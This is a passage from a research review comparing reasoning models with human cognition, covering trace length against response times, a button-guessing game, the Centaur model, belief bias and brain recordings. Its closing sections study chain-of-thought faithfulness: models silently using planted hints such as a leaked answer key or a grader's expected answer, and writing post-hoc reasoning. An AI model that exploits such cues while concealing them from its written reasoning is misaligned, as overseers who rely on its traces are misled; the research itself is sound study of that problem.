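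*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Y. Hu and colleagues, 2026) partially tests the training-data explanation by studying distillation, in which a smaller model learns from another model's traces. DeepSeek-R1's trace lengths had a mean correlation of 0.640 with human response times, compared with 0.341 for the distilled models. If copying demonstrations were enough to produce the match, the distilled models should have kept more of it. The result therefore counts against the simplest version of the explanation, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.044) and the distilled models' smaller size may explain some of it.

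### Reasoning budgets and harder sums

In May 2026, Hu and Wang tested whether the match between reasoning length and human response time depends on how much reasoning a model may do. They used two GPT-OSS models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, which have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Trace length correlated with human response time on all six tasks at every setting, with coefficients from 0.24 to 0.91. The average coefficient barely changed between settings, and the cross-task correlation stayed at about 0.89.

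By Hu and Wang's own standard, this stability is weak evidence that extra reasoning leaves the match unchanged. They state in their methods that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length of the traces. In arithmetic, the traces were almost equally long at the low and high settings, and in the other tasks, the differences between settings were small compared with those between tasks. Hu and Wang infer, perhaps correctly, that the setting acts as a ceiling on length, which would affect only traces that would otherwise exceed it. They also computed Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference between settings with how well they fit no difference. The values were between 0.41 and 0.43, and by convention anything between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

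Hu and Wang's arithmetic comparisons are stronger evidence. They checked whether models wrote more for subtraction than for addition, for sums with a carry than for sums without one, for three numbers than for two, and for two-digit numbers than for single digits. They made each comparison with the problems written in digits and in words, for two models and three settings. In 47 of the 48 cases, the average trace was longer for the problems that take people longer. The settings hardly changed the traces, so the 48 cases amount to little more than 16 separate tests, but the result would still be consistent across those 16.

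That tally counts only the direction of each difference, not its size, so it is consistent with the nearly equal token counts that Vankov and colleagues found for single-digit and two-digit sums. A model may write slightly more tokens for the larger numbers while people take much longer.

The carry comparison comes closest to a test of procedure, because the school method needs an extra step for each carry. People took significantly longer over sums with a carry when the numbers were in digits (p = 0.007) but not when they were in words (p = 0.26). The larger GPT-OSS model also wrote significantly more for carries in digits, but the smaller one did not. Hu and Wang argue that a general tendency to write at length wouldn't produce such a specific pattern. However, finding a significant effect in one format but not the other is weak evidence that the effect differs between formats, for people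 or for models.

### Separating effort from problem length

Longer problems take people longer to read, and a model may write more about them simply because it restates them. The correlation between tokens and times could then come from the length of the problem. Researchers can check this with a partial correlation, which removes from both measures whatever length predicts and then correlates what is left. If K stands for tokens, T for response time and L for problem length,

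partial correlation = (r(K,T) − r(K,L) × r(T,L)) / √((1 − r(K,L)²)(1 − r(T,L)²)).

Suppose tokens and times correlate at 0.60, tokens and length at 0.70, and times and length at 0.67. If length were the only connection between tokens and times, they would still correlate at 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.469. The observed 0.60 is only 0.131 higher, so

partial correlation = 0.131 / √(0.51 × 0.551) ≈ 0.25.

Correcting for reading time reduces a seemingly substantial correlation to a modest one. The correction can also remove some real effort along with the reading time, because a sum of three numbers is both longer and harder than a sum of two.

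The figure of 0.67 is close to a real correlation of 0.669, which *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) found between problem length and human response time. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one of the study's problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers "had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that Alec's phone rang during a performance, which is the better one, and that he jumped up in front of everyone. The study's 120 participants each solved 40 of its 160 problems.

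Trace length still correlated with human response time in all seven reasoning models after controlling for problem length, so problem length doesn't fully explain the relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.229 for Qwen3-32B to 0.552 for GPT-OSS-120B, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.327.

Arthur chose abduction because a model can often recognise a hard syllogism by its form, and could write more about it without doing more reasoning. He argues that the form of an abduction problem doesn't indicate how hard the choice between explanations will be. That reduces the risk of such shortcuts but probably doesn't remove it, because a model might have learnt to write more whenever two explanations look equally plausible at a glance.

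Hu and Wang attribute the match between models' reasoning length and human response times to training with outcome rewards. If so, DeepSeek-R1 should match people clearly better than DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in long reasoning. When V3 was told to think step by step, its output length had a partial correlation of 0.197 with human times. This was the lowest value in the study, but it did not differ significantly from R1's 0.327. The study's 160 problems were too few to establish that R1 matches people better.

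Arthur also found that a single trace per problem can understate the match. He first ran each model once, always taking the most probable next token. When he let GPT-OSS-20B choose its tokens with some randomness and averaged the lengths over 25 runs, its partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.23 to 0.32, while R1's smaller increase could be due to chance. Averaging over runs removes some of the random variation in length, just as averaging over people does for response times.

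### Judgements without a correct answer

Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, as do the tasks developers use for outcome rewards. In a study first posted in 2025 and later revised, Davidson tested whether the match extends to judgements with no correct answer. He showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to violate a policy on hate speech. He set the difficulty in advance by varying the language. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but harder if both contain the same slur, because the reader then has to weigh other things, such as the replies.

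When the two posts contained the same slur, people took about 31% longer, and six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. This is better evidence than a correlation alone because Davidson changed the difficulty himself. The summaries of Gemini's traces also mentioned secondary features, such as replies and likes, more often when the slurs were identical.

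For individual decisions, trace length and response time correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions by the combination of language in the two posts, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging can produce a gap this large. The roughly 27,000 decisions covered 28 combinations, or nearly 1,000 decisions per combination. If the combination accounts for 4% of the variation in individual response times, averaging 1,000 decisions reduces the other 96% to about 0.1% of the original variation. Nearly all the variation that remains then comes from the combination.

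Neither figure gives the true strength of the match. A single person's response time is very noisy, so the human ceiling for individual decisions must also be low. The grouped figure discards everything about a pair except its language. It shows that similarly offensive posts are harder for both people and models to compare, but it can't show whether the same replies or topics slow them down.

The match also has limits. In October 2026, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, reported tests with invented Italian words, which look like Italian but have no meaning. In the first experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. In the second, another 60 people saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini made the same choices, either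 with plain instructions or with instructions to answer as a young native speaker of Italian. The correlations between their token counts and human response times were as follows:

| Experiment and instructions | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented options, plain | −0.10 | 0.28 |
| Invented options, native speaker | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Real options, plain | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Real options, native speaker | −0.05 | 0.16 |

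Only o4-mini's 0.28 was significant (p = 0.046). If there were no real relationship, eight independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about one time in three. o4-mini wrote more about items on which people's choices were more evenly split, but only in the second experiment.

Each correlation is based on only 50 items. If the true correlation were 0.3, an experiment of that size would find a significant result only slightly more than half the time, so Chen and colleagues advise caution. But DeepSeek-R1's four correlations average 0.02, which makes a correlation as high as its 0.327 on abductive problems seem unlikely here. One possible reason for the low correlations is that people judge invented words by their resemblance to real ones, which involves little deliberate reasoning. Models also split words into tokens that may not match their meaningful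 parts, so what makes an item hard for a model may differ from what makes it hard for a person.

### Different procedures with the same order of difficulty

Reasoning models tend to write more on the sums, logic problems and moderation decisions that take people longer. The best-supported explanation is that both models and people respond to difficulty, but a model might instead be responding to a sign of difficulty that it learnt in training.

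A shared procedure is a much stronger claim. Suppose one child adds by counting up from the larger number and another always counts up from the first number. Both need two counts for 8 + 2, seven for 8 + 7 and four for 9 + 4, so their times would correlate perfectly. On 2 + 7, the child who starts from the larger number needs two counts and the other needs seven. A high correlation can only rule out procedures that predict a different order for the problems in the test. Researchers who want evidence about procedure therefore need problems for which the likely procedures predict different results, and most of these studies didn't choose their problems that way.

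Comparing attempts at the same problem is another way to find differences that averages conceal. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, did this with published data on people and five reasoning models. Both groups took longer on harder problems, as in the earlier studies. But on any given problem, people spent less time when they got it wrong, while models wrote more. Invented numbers show how both patterns can hold at once:

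| | People, right | People, wrong | Model, right | Model, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
| Hard problem | 30 seconds | 25 seconds | 900 tokens | 1,500 tokens |

Every column increases from the easy problem to the hard one, so comparing problems would show excellent agreement between people and the model. Within each row, however, people and the model go in opposite directions. Hurried participants could produce part of the human pattern, because they are both quick and often wrong, but the result suggests that people tend to give up on a problem that is going badly, while models keep writing. Deciding when to stop is part of reasoning, and models do it differently from people even though their average effort rises and falls together across problems.

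## Comparisons of choices and errors through cognitive models

Two solvers can find the same problems hard and still get different ones wrong, so researchers also compare which answers people and models choose. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would give the same answer to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, they share many more errors than chance would produce, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69. Accuracy is 80% for both solvers in either case, so it can't reveal this.

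Researchers can use cognitive models to explain why people and language models make the same errors, since agreement alone doesn't show the cause. A cognitive model is a set of equations with a few adjustable numbers for things such as forgetting or indecision. Researchers fit these numbers to the choices of each person or language model, so they can compare the two on the same scales.

### Two ways to lose the button game

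Guiomar and colleagues designed their button game for this kind of fitting. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. Fifty people came to an hour-long competition, and 46 of them finished all 100 games. The language models played a text version with the same instructions. Up to three buttons were unavailable in each round, so a player whose favourite was missing had to press another. This helps distinguish players who follow the evidence from those who repeat their earlier choices.

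The best strategy is to press the available button most likely to be the odd one out, and to name the most likely button at the end. It wins 67.8% of games. To divide up a player's shortfall, the researchers kept the player's presses but replaced the final choice with the best one that those presses allowed:

sampling loss = best strategy's success − success with the player's presses and the best final choice,
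inference loss = success with the player's presses and the best final choice − player's actual success.

In percentage points, the losses were as follows:

| | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning (average) | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Subtracting both losses from 67.8% gives a success rate of about 60% in each row, although the strengths are reversed.

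Eight models played with both low and high reasoning effort. High effort reduced their inference loss by 10.9 points on average, from about 13.8 to 2.9, which is lower than people's. It reduced their sampling loss by only 3.0 points. People had significantly lower sampling loss than the models in all but one condition. Too little reasoning is unlikely to explain this gap, since gpt-oss-20b wrote more tokens when choosing what to press than when making its final choice.

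People's advantage may come partly from the design of the game. The best rule is to keep testing the leading suspect, so anyone who habitually tests a favourite theory would do well. Guiomar and colleagues used only one set of odds, and they acknowledge that other settings might call for different strategies.

### One update and a forgetful player

Before the first press, each button has a probability of 0.25 of being the odd one out. Suppose button A shows red. It would do so with probability 0.9 if it were the odd one and 0.5 if it were not, so by Bayes' rule

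P(A is the odd one, given red) = (0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.225 / 0.6 = 0.375.

Each of the other buttons falls to about 0.208. Each further red from a button multiplies its odds against each other button by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

The researchers' equations allow for imperfect memory. They add up the evidence as logarithms and, for a forgetful player, give the evidence from press u this weight after press t:

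weight = e^(−β(t − u)).

With β = 0, memory is perfect. With a positive β, old evidence fades. The first red gives the forgetful player the same 0.375, because nothing has had time to fade. Now suppose that β is 0.69, which halves the weight of evidence with each later press, and that A shows red again and then C shows red:

| After this press | Perfect memory: A | Perfect memory: C | Forgetful: A | Forgetful: C |
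|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shows red | 0.375 | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.208 |
| A shows red again | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| C shows red | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The forgetful player now favours C, although A has shown red twice and C only once. A negative β describes a "stubborn" player, who gives later evidence less weight than earlier evidence. With β = −0.69, this player still favours A over C, by 0.43 to 0.21. That choice is correct, but the player reaches it by underweighting later evidence, a flaw we could detect only in games where late evidence should change the player's mind.

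### What the fitted numbers show

Memory is one of four families of parameters in the latest version of the study:

| Family | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Memory (β) | The weight of old evidence relative to new |
| Strategy (m, κ) | How strongly the evidence guides presses (m) and the final choice (κ) |
| Choice bias (ω, γ) | A preference for particular buttons (ω) and a tendency to press the same one again (γ) |
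| Occlusion awareness (θ) | How reliably the player avoids unavailable buttons |

In the example, a player with perfect memory, no bias and κ = 1 would name A 46% of the time, which is the probability that A is the odd one. With κ = 2, the player would name A 67% of the time, and with a very large κ, nearly always.

Among the language models, κ alone accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss. High reasoning effort moved β towards zero and raised κ, so models kept better track of the evidence and acted on it more decisively. Both changes brought them closer to people, while m changed less.

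The equations describe final choices better than presses. In games simulated from the fitted parameters, inference losses correlated with the real ones at 0.95 and sampling losses at 0.75. Memory accounted for 27% of the variation in sampling loss and m for 8%, so much of the gap between people and models in choosing evidence remains unexplained. The comparison also pools all the people into a single player. If some were forgetful and others stubborn, the pooled β could be near zero even though few individuals had good memories.

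Guiomar and colleagues also looked for signs of these differences inside gpt-oss-20b. In one example game, the evidence favoured C until about round 11 and then A. With low reasoning effort, the network's activity stayed close to the pattern typical of choosing C. With high effort, it settled near the pattern for A from round 14. This matches the prediction from the fitted numbers, but it is a correlation in one game and doesn't show that the activity caused the choice.

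### Centaur, a language model trained on human choices

A model fitted to the button game can't be used for a memory test or a gamble. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to cover such tasks with one model, Centaur. They assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the transcript up to that point. They left the original network unchanged and trained added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number.

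The main measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when a model gave high probabilities to the choices people actually made:

score = average of −ln(probability given to the person's actual choice).

On participants left out of the training data, Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models built for each task. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the choices participants made. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

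The team then tried experiments that were not in the training data:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Known task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The logic result improves on Llama's, but the predictions are not necessarily good. Questions on that test normally have five options, and a model that gave each option a 20% probability would score ln 5, or about 1.61. Some responses may have been harder to predict than a choice among five, which would make the comparison less unfavourable.

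Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person throughout a session, because the model is shown everything the person did before. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play three games in which it saw its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one game, players choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and it explored the less familiar option about as much as people did.

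### What Centaur's predictions depend on

People's choices are partly predictable from their earlier choices, whatever the task. Suppose participants repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A model that knows only this would score

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50,

compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. It would know nothing about the task.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur still beat the specialised models when Xie and Zhu removed the psychological task from its input, but it did worse than those models on other tasks when they removed the history of choices.

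Nai Ding and Wei Liu of Zhejiang University ran a related test in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered its input in three ways:

- Without the instructions, but with the description of what happened in the session, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- With only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two.
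- With a false instruction always to output the letter J, it beat them on all four. A model that obeyed the instruction would have predicted J every time.

Ding and Liu conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. However, it predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it did use the context. The false instruction is also a weak test of understanding. Centaur is meant to predict what participants did, and a person who read the instruction and then saw participants choosing other letters would also stop predicting J. The result with only the choices is stronger evidence for their conclusion, because that input doesn't describe the task.

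Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the Centaur authors did not answer its questions about the critique before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the site that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof.

The button game is a harder test, because Centaur has to play it instead of predicting the choices of a person already playing. Guiomar and colleagues found that Centaur models won about as often as random guessing would, and no more often than comparable Llama models. Their fitted parameters were far from the human ones and typical of forgetful, indecisive players. A model that reproduced human behaviour in any experiment should have won about 61% of the games.

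Other critics object that even perfect prediction would not explain anything. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks the basic limits of a human mind and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. This objection matters more to someone studying process-level alignment than to someone who only needs to forecast people's choices.

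### Later work from the Centaur team

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports new evidence that Centaur generalises. Its larger collection, Psych-201, has about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside Centaur's training data, Centaur predicted responses better than the model it was built from, with an average effect size of 0.28 standard deviations. This is some evidence against the charge that Centaur merely memorised its tasks, but a general strategy of using earlier choices to predict later ones could also carry over to new tasks.

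The same study finds that ordinary training after pretraining makes models worse at predicting human choices. The average decline was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the decline from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Trained models may be too certain of one answer, but the study finds that this cannot be the only cause, because the answers they rated most likely also became less accurate predictions. The result agrees with Shapira and colleagues' finding from repeated games.

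This appears to conflict with the button game results, where more reasoning made models' conclusions more like people's. The difference is probably due to how well people do at each task. People play the button game with close to the best strategy, so a model that improves at it also tends to become more human-like. In tasks where people make systematic errors, improvement makes a model less like them.

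In October 2026, two members of the Centaur team published a very different model. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built CORE from ideas that psychologists have used for decades. It reads a transcript as a sequence of speech sounds and keeps a memory that links cues to what followed them. At each step it lets old links fade, predicts the input from memory and stores only what it failed to predict:

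new memory = faded old memory + learning rate × (input − predicted input) × cue.

Several such memories sit on top of one another. Centaur has about 100,000 times as many parameters as CORE, yet CORE predicted choices better in 47 of 62 studies. Binz and Schulz trained CORE on Psych-201, whereas Centaur was originally trained only on the smaller Psych-101, which may explain part of CORE's advantage.

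They also had CORE simulate whole experiments, and it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original studies reported. Without fading memory, it reproduced 42. CORE did best on learning from rewards and on exploration, with 21 of 22 effects, and worst on language and social judgement, with 7 of 12. For example, it detected ungrammatical sentences no better than chance.

Binz and Schulz suggest that CORE fails at such tasks because it was trained only on experiments and so lacks the knowledge people bring to the laboratory. But if a small network like CORE, with no general knowledge of language, can predict most laboratory choices, then Centaur's success at predicting them is weak evidence that it understands the tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) supports this conclusion. Across fourteen models trained on Psych-101, training on human choices mattered about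 ten times more than model size.

### When belief overrides logic

Language models can share people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Here are two arguments that separate belief from logic:

- All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. So whales can walk. (Valid, but hard to believe.)
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. (Invalid, but easy to believe.)

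Psychologists call this a content effect, and they have studied it in syllogisms like these since at least the early 1980s. A simple way to measure it is

content effect = accuracy when belief and logic agree − accuracy when they conflict.

A solver who gets 95% of the first kind right and 65% of the second has a content effect of 30 points. If the test has equal numbers of each, that solver's overall accuracy is 80%, the same as for a solver who gets 80% of each kind right and has no content effect.

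Most early evidence on language models comes from systems that did not write long reasoning traces. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that Lampinen and colleagues found models significantly more accurate on syllogisms with plausible conclusions. The same group found a similar bias in Wason's selection task, according to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), and later researchers extended the result to other rules of logic.

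People and models can share a bias for different reasons. A person may accept a believable conclusion without checking the argument, while a model may have learnt from text which conclusions usually follow. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) looked inside models and found a mechanism for syllogisms that works regardless of content but is entangled with the model's knowledge of the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) adds that the interference comes from additional attention heads, components that move information between words. This suggests that these models have a logical procedure but fail because belief interferes with it.

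SemEval, a yearly competition in language technology, made content effects the subject of a task in 2026. Its score divides accuracy by a penalty:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

With both measures in percentage points, the solver with a content effect of 30 would score 80 / 4.43 ≈ 18, and the unbiased solver would score 80. Even a content effect of one point would reduce the score from 80 to 47, so the score strongly favours methods that remove belief. In the UFAL-CUNI system, a language model translates each sentence into logical notation, and a theorem prover then decides whether the argument is valid. Belief can still distort the translation, but it can't directly affect the verdict. This approach suits a task whose answers can be checked, but people don't reason this way.

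The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues gives indirect evidence about recent reasoning models. Post-training reduced the match with human responses most in reasoning tasks and studies of language. The researchers suggest that rewarding correct answers overwrites human biases that base models had picked up from text. If so, content effects should be smaller in reasoning models, but the study can't confirm this because its reasoning category covers more than belief and logic.

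A direct test would give a model arguments that share a form but differ in content, each with and without a reasoning trace. Suitable problems are easy to produce. For instance, *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) produced 480 syllogisms, half of them valid, by filling 8 argument templates with 20 sets of words for each of three kinds of content.

### Brain recordings during play

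Brain recordings can also be compared, and they can show differences between two systems that make the same choices. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people learning simple video games without being told the rules. A scanner measured blood oxygen in the brain, an indirect sign of neural activity, while the players worked out what each coloured square on a grid did. Eight open reasoning models played the same games from a text description of the grid.

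The models discovered how to win a level in about as many steps as people. Botos and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of these step counts on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means the distributions are identical. DeepSeek V4-Pro was closest to people at 0.28, and a conventional game-playing network was at 3.07. The models had help from their instructions, which described how such games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules.

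People and models differed more after the first win. People needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models replayed their first winning route exactly, including detours they had identified as unnecessary in their reasoning traces. This replaying, which would not appear in a test that stopped at the first win, was less common in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

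For the brain comparison, the researchers showed each model the screens a person had seen and recorded the network's internal activity just before it would have answered. They used this activity to predict the person's brain signal and correlated the prediction with recordings they had set aside. In visual areas, the best models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best conventional game-playing network was below 0.015. Other brain areas showed proportionally similar differences.

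A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in the signal. Brain recordings are noisy, and Botos and colleagues note that similar studies of people listening to stories report values in this range. They could not easily estimate a human ceiling because no two people played the same game in the same way. It is therefore unclear how much of the predictable signal the models captured. The comparisons between models are more informative. An untrained network with the same design did much worse than the trained one, which shows that the match depends on what the model learnt.

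However, Botos and colleagues conclude that the measure reflects how a model represents the current state of the game, not how it plans or learns, so the match doesn't concern reasoning. The models wrote no reasoning trace before the measurement, and the researchers cleared their context between screens. The result hardly changed when the researchers added hints about the game to the instructions or removed 90% of the earlier observations. The best match also came from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, not from V4-Pro, the model whose play was most like people's.

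In a similar earlier comparison, which used a game in which one choice leads to another, training Centaur on human choices improved its match with brain activity. According to *Minimal Cognitive Grid*, a summary of the critique *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), agents with no training on human data from that game predicted behaviour and brain activity about as well. A model can therefore match brain activity well without having learnt from people's choices.

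To compare planning itself, researchers would need to record a model's activity while it plays. But once the model makes a different move from the person, their screens differ, and Botos and colleagues have not yet found a way to keep the two games aligned.

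## Experiments that alter the model's written reasoning or its internal states

Most of the comparisons so far assume that a reasoning trace shows how the model reached its answer. If a trace resembles a think-aloud protocol but the answer came from some other computation in the network, the resemblance shows only that the model writes like a person. Researchers test whether the trace influenced the answer by changing the question, the trace or the network's internal activity and checking whether the answer changes.

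Likeness to human reasoning and faithfulness are separate properties, as four invented ways of adding 147 and 291 show:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | The trace adds column by column and carries a 1, and the model gets 438 from those lines. | The trace shows the same carrying, but the network computes 438 with helices and would give it whatever the trace said. |
| Not human-like | The trace converts both numbers to binary, adds them and converts the total back, and the model uses the result. | The trace contains the working for an unrelated sum, and the model then answers 438. |

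A reasoning trace is evidence that a model reasons as people do only if it is both faithful and human-like. Readers can't tell a faithful trace from an unfaithful one with the same wording. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually infer unfaithfulness from inconsistent behaviour, because the network's mechanisms are hard to interpret directly. One sign is that a model gives contradictory answers and supports each with a different strategy. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A.

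### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. They added a misleading cue to a question, such as an answer supposedly favoured by an expert, and found that it shifted models' answers although the traces didn't mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied this test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. The measure covers only cases in which the hint changed the answer:

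acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all answers changed by the hint).

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, their reasoning traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young then tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered too:

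| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone accessed the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic's study, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the trace depended on the hint. For the professor hint, it gave a rate of 53.9%, while a second procedure that accepted certain key phrases as sufficient gave 97.3%.

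Chance may also have lowered some of the acknowledgement rates. Young counts a hint as influential whenever a model switches to the answer the hint suggests, even if the model switched for another reason. In a sixth condition, he only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to it 186 times. If all those switches were due to chance, and chance also caused 186 of the 650 cases in the first row, the hint influenced only 464 of them. Its acknowledgement rate would then be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

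In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a companion study of nearly the same cases, Young (2026) searched traces and final answers separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared only in the trace, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. People who read only the final answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements. But the search is crude. One keyword for the "chose this answer before" hint was "consistent", which could easily appear in a trace that doesn't refer to the hint.

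### Omission and unfaithfulness

In the position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. They recommend that researchers verify a trace before treating it as an explanation. Responding to this line of argument in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test treats an incomplete trace as an unfaithful one. A trace must compress an enormous parallel computation into a few paragraphs, so it always leaves something out.

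Their experiments support the distinction. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests. More computation raised the share of traces that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it. For instance, a professor's supposed opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for option C and then choose C because of that argument. The trace omits the professor's opinion but still contains part of the process that produced the answer.

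This reply is a convincing criticism of the measure, but it doesn't make such a trace safe to rely on, since a reader still wouldn't learn why the argument was one-sided. Omitting the hint also isn't evidence that models differ from people, because the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment failed to mention what had influenced them too. Oddly, though, Young reports that when Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

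### Cutting the trace short

Stopping the model partway through its trace and making it answer tests more directly whether the answer depends on the trace. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and, according to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), found that the answer often stayed the same, especially in larger models. If the answer was already fixed by that point, the rest of the trace could be what *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls post-hoc reasoning, steps written to justify a conclusion instead of reaching it.

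In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced early answers with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a model's final answer from the network's internal activity. On easy questions that mainly require recall, the probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B long before a monitor reading the traces could. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions but only up to 30% on difficult science questions, with similar accuracy in both cases. More of the trace therefore seems to matter for hard problems.

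*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point in a model's written reasoning at which the text so far is enough to reproduce the final answer. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the text before that point, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they corrupted 20% of the text after it. The later text often included passages in which the model questioned or rechecked its answer, but these had little or no effect on the final answer.

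Such passages would count as verification or monitoring in the coding schemes used to compare traces with think-aloud protocols. Part of the apparent resemblance to careful human reasoners may therefore come from text that has no effect on the answer. But a person's check can also be real and leave the answer unchanged, because it finds no error. To distinguish real checks from empty ones, researchers would need to examine cases where the first answer was wrong and see whether the check corrects it. Boppana and colleagues provide some evidence that backtracking can be real. They found it almost exclusively in responses where probes showed a large change in the predicted answer. The same response could still contain both real backtracking and a pointless recheck at the end.

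### Inserting an error

Researchers can also change one step and let the model continue. *Project Ariadne* (2026) formalises the procedure. If q is the question and s₁ to sₙ are the steps of the trace, the researchers replace step k with a contradictory step s′ₖ, have the model write the later steps again and compare the answers:

original answer = f(q, s₁, …, sₖ, …, sₙ),
new answer = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, …, s*ₙ).

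In the trace for 147 + 291, a researcher might change "the tens add up to 13, carry 1" to "the tens add up to 13, carry 0". An answer of 338 would show that the model used the altered line. An answer of 438 is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the line, or it may have detected the mistake and corrected it, as a careful person would.

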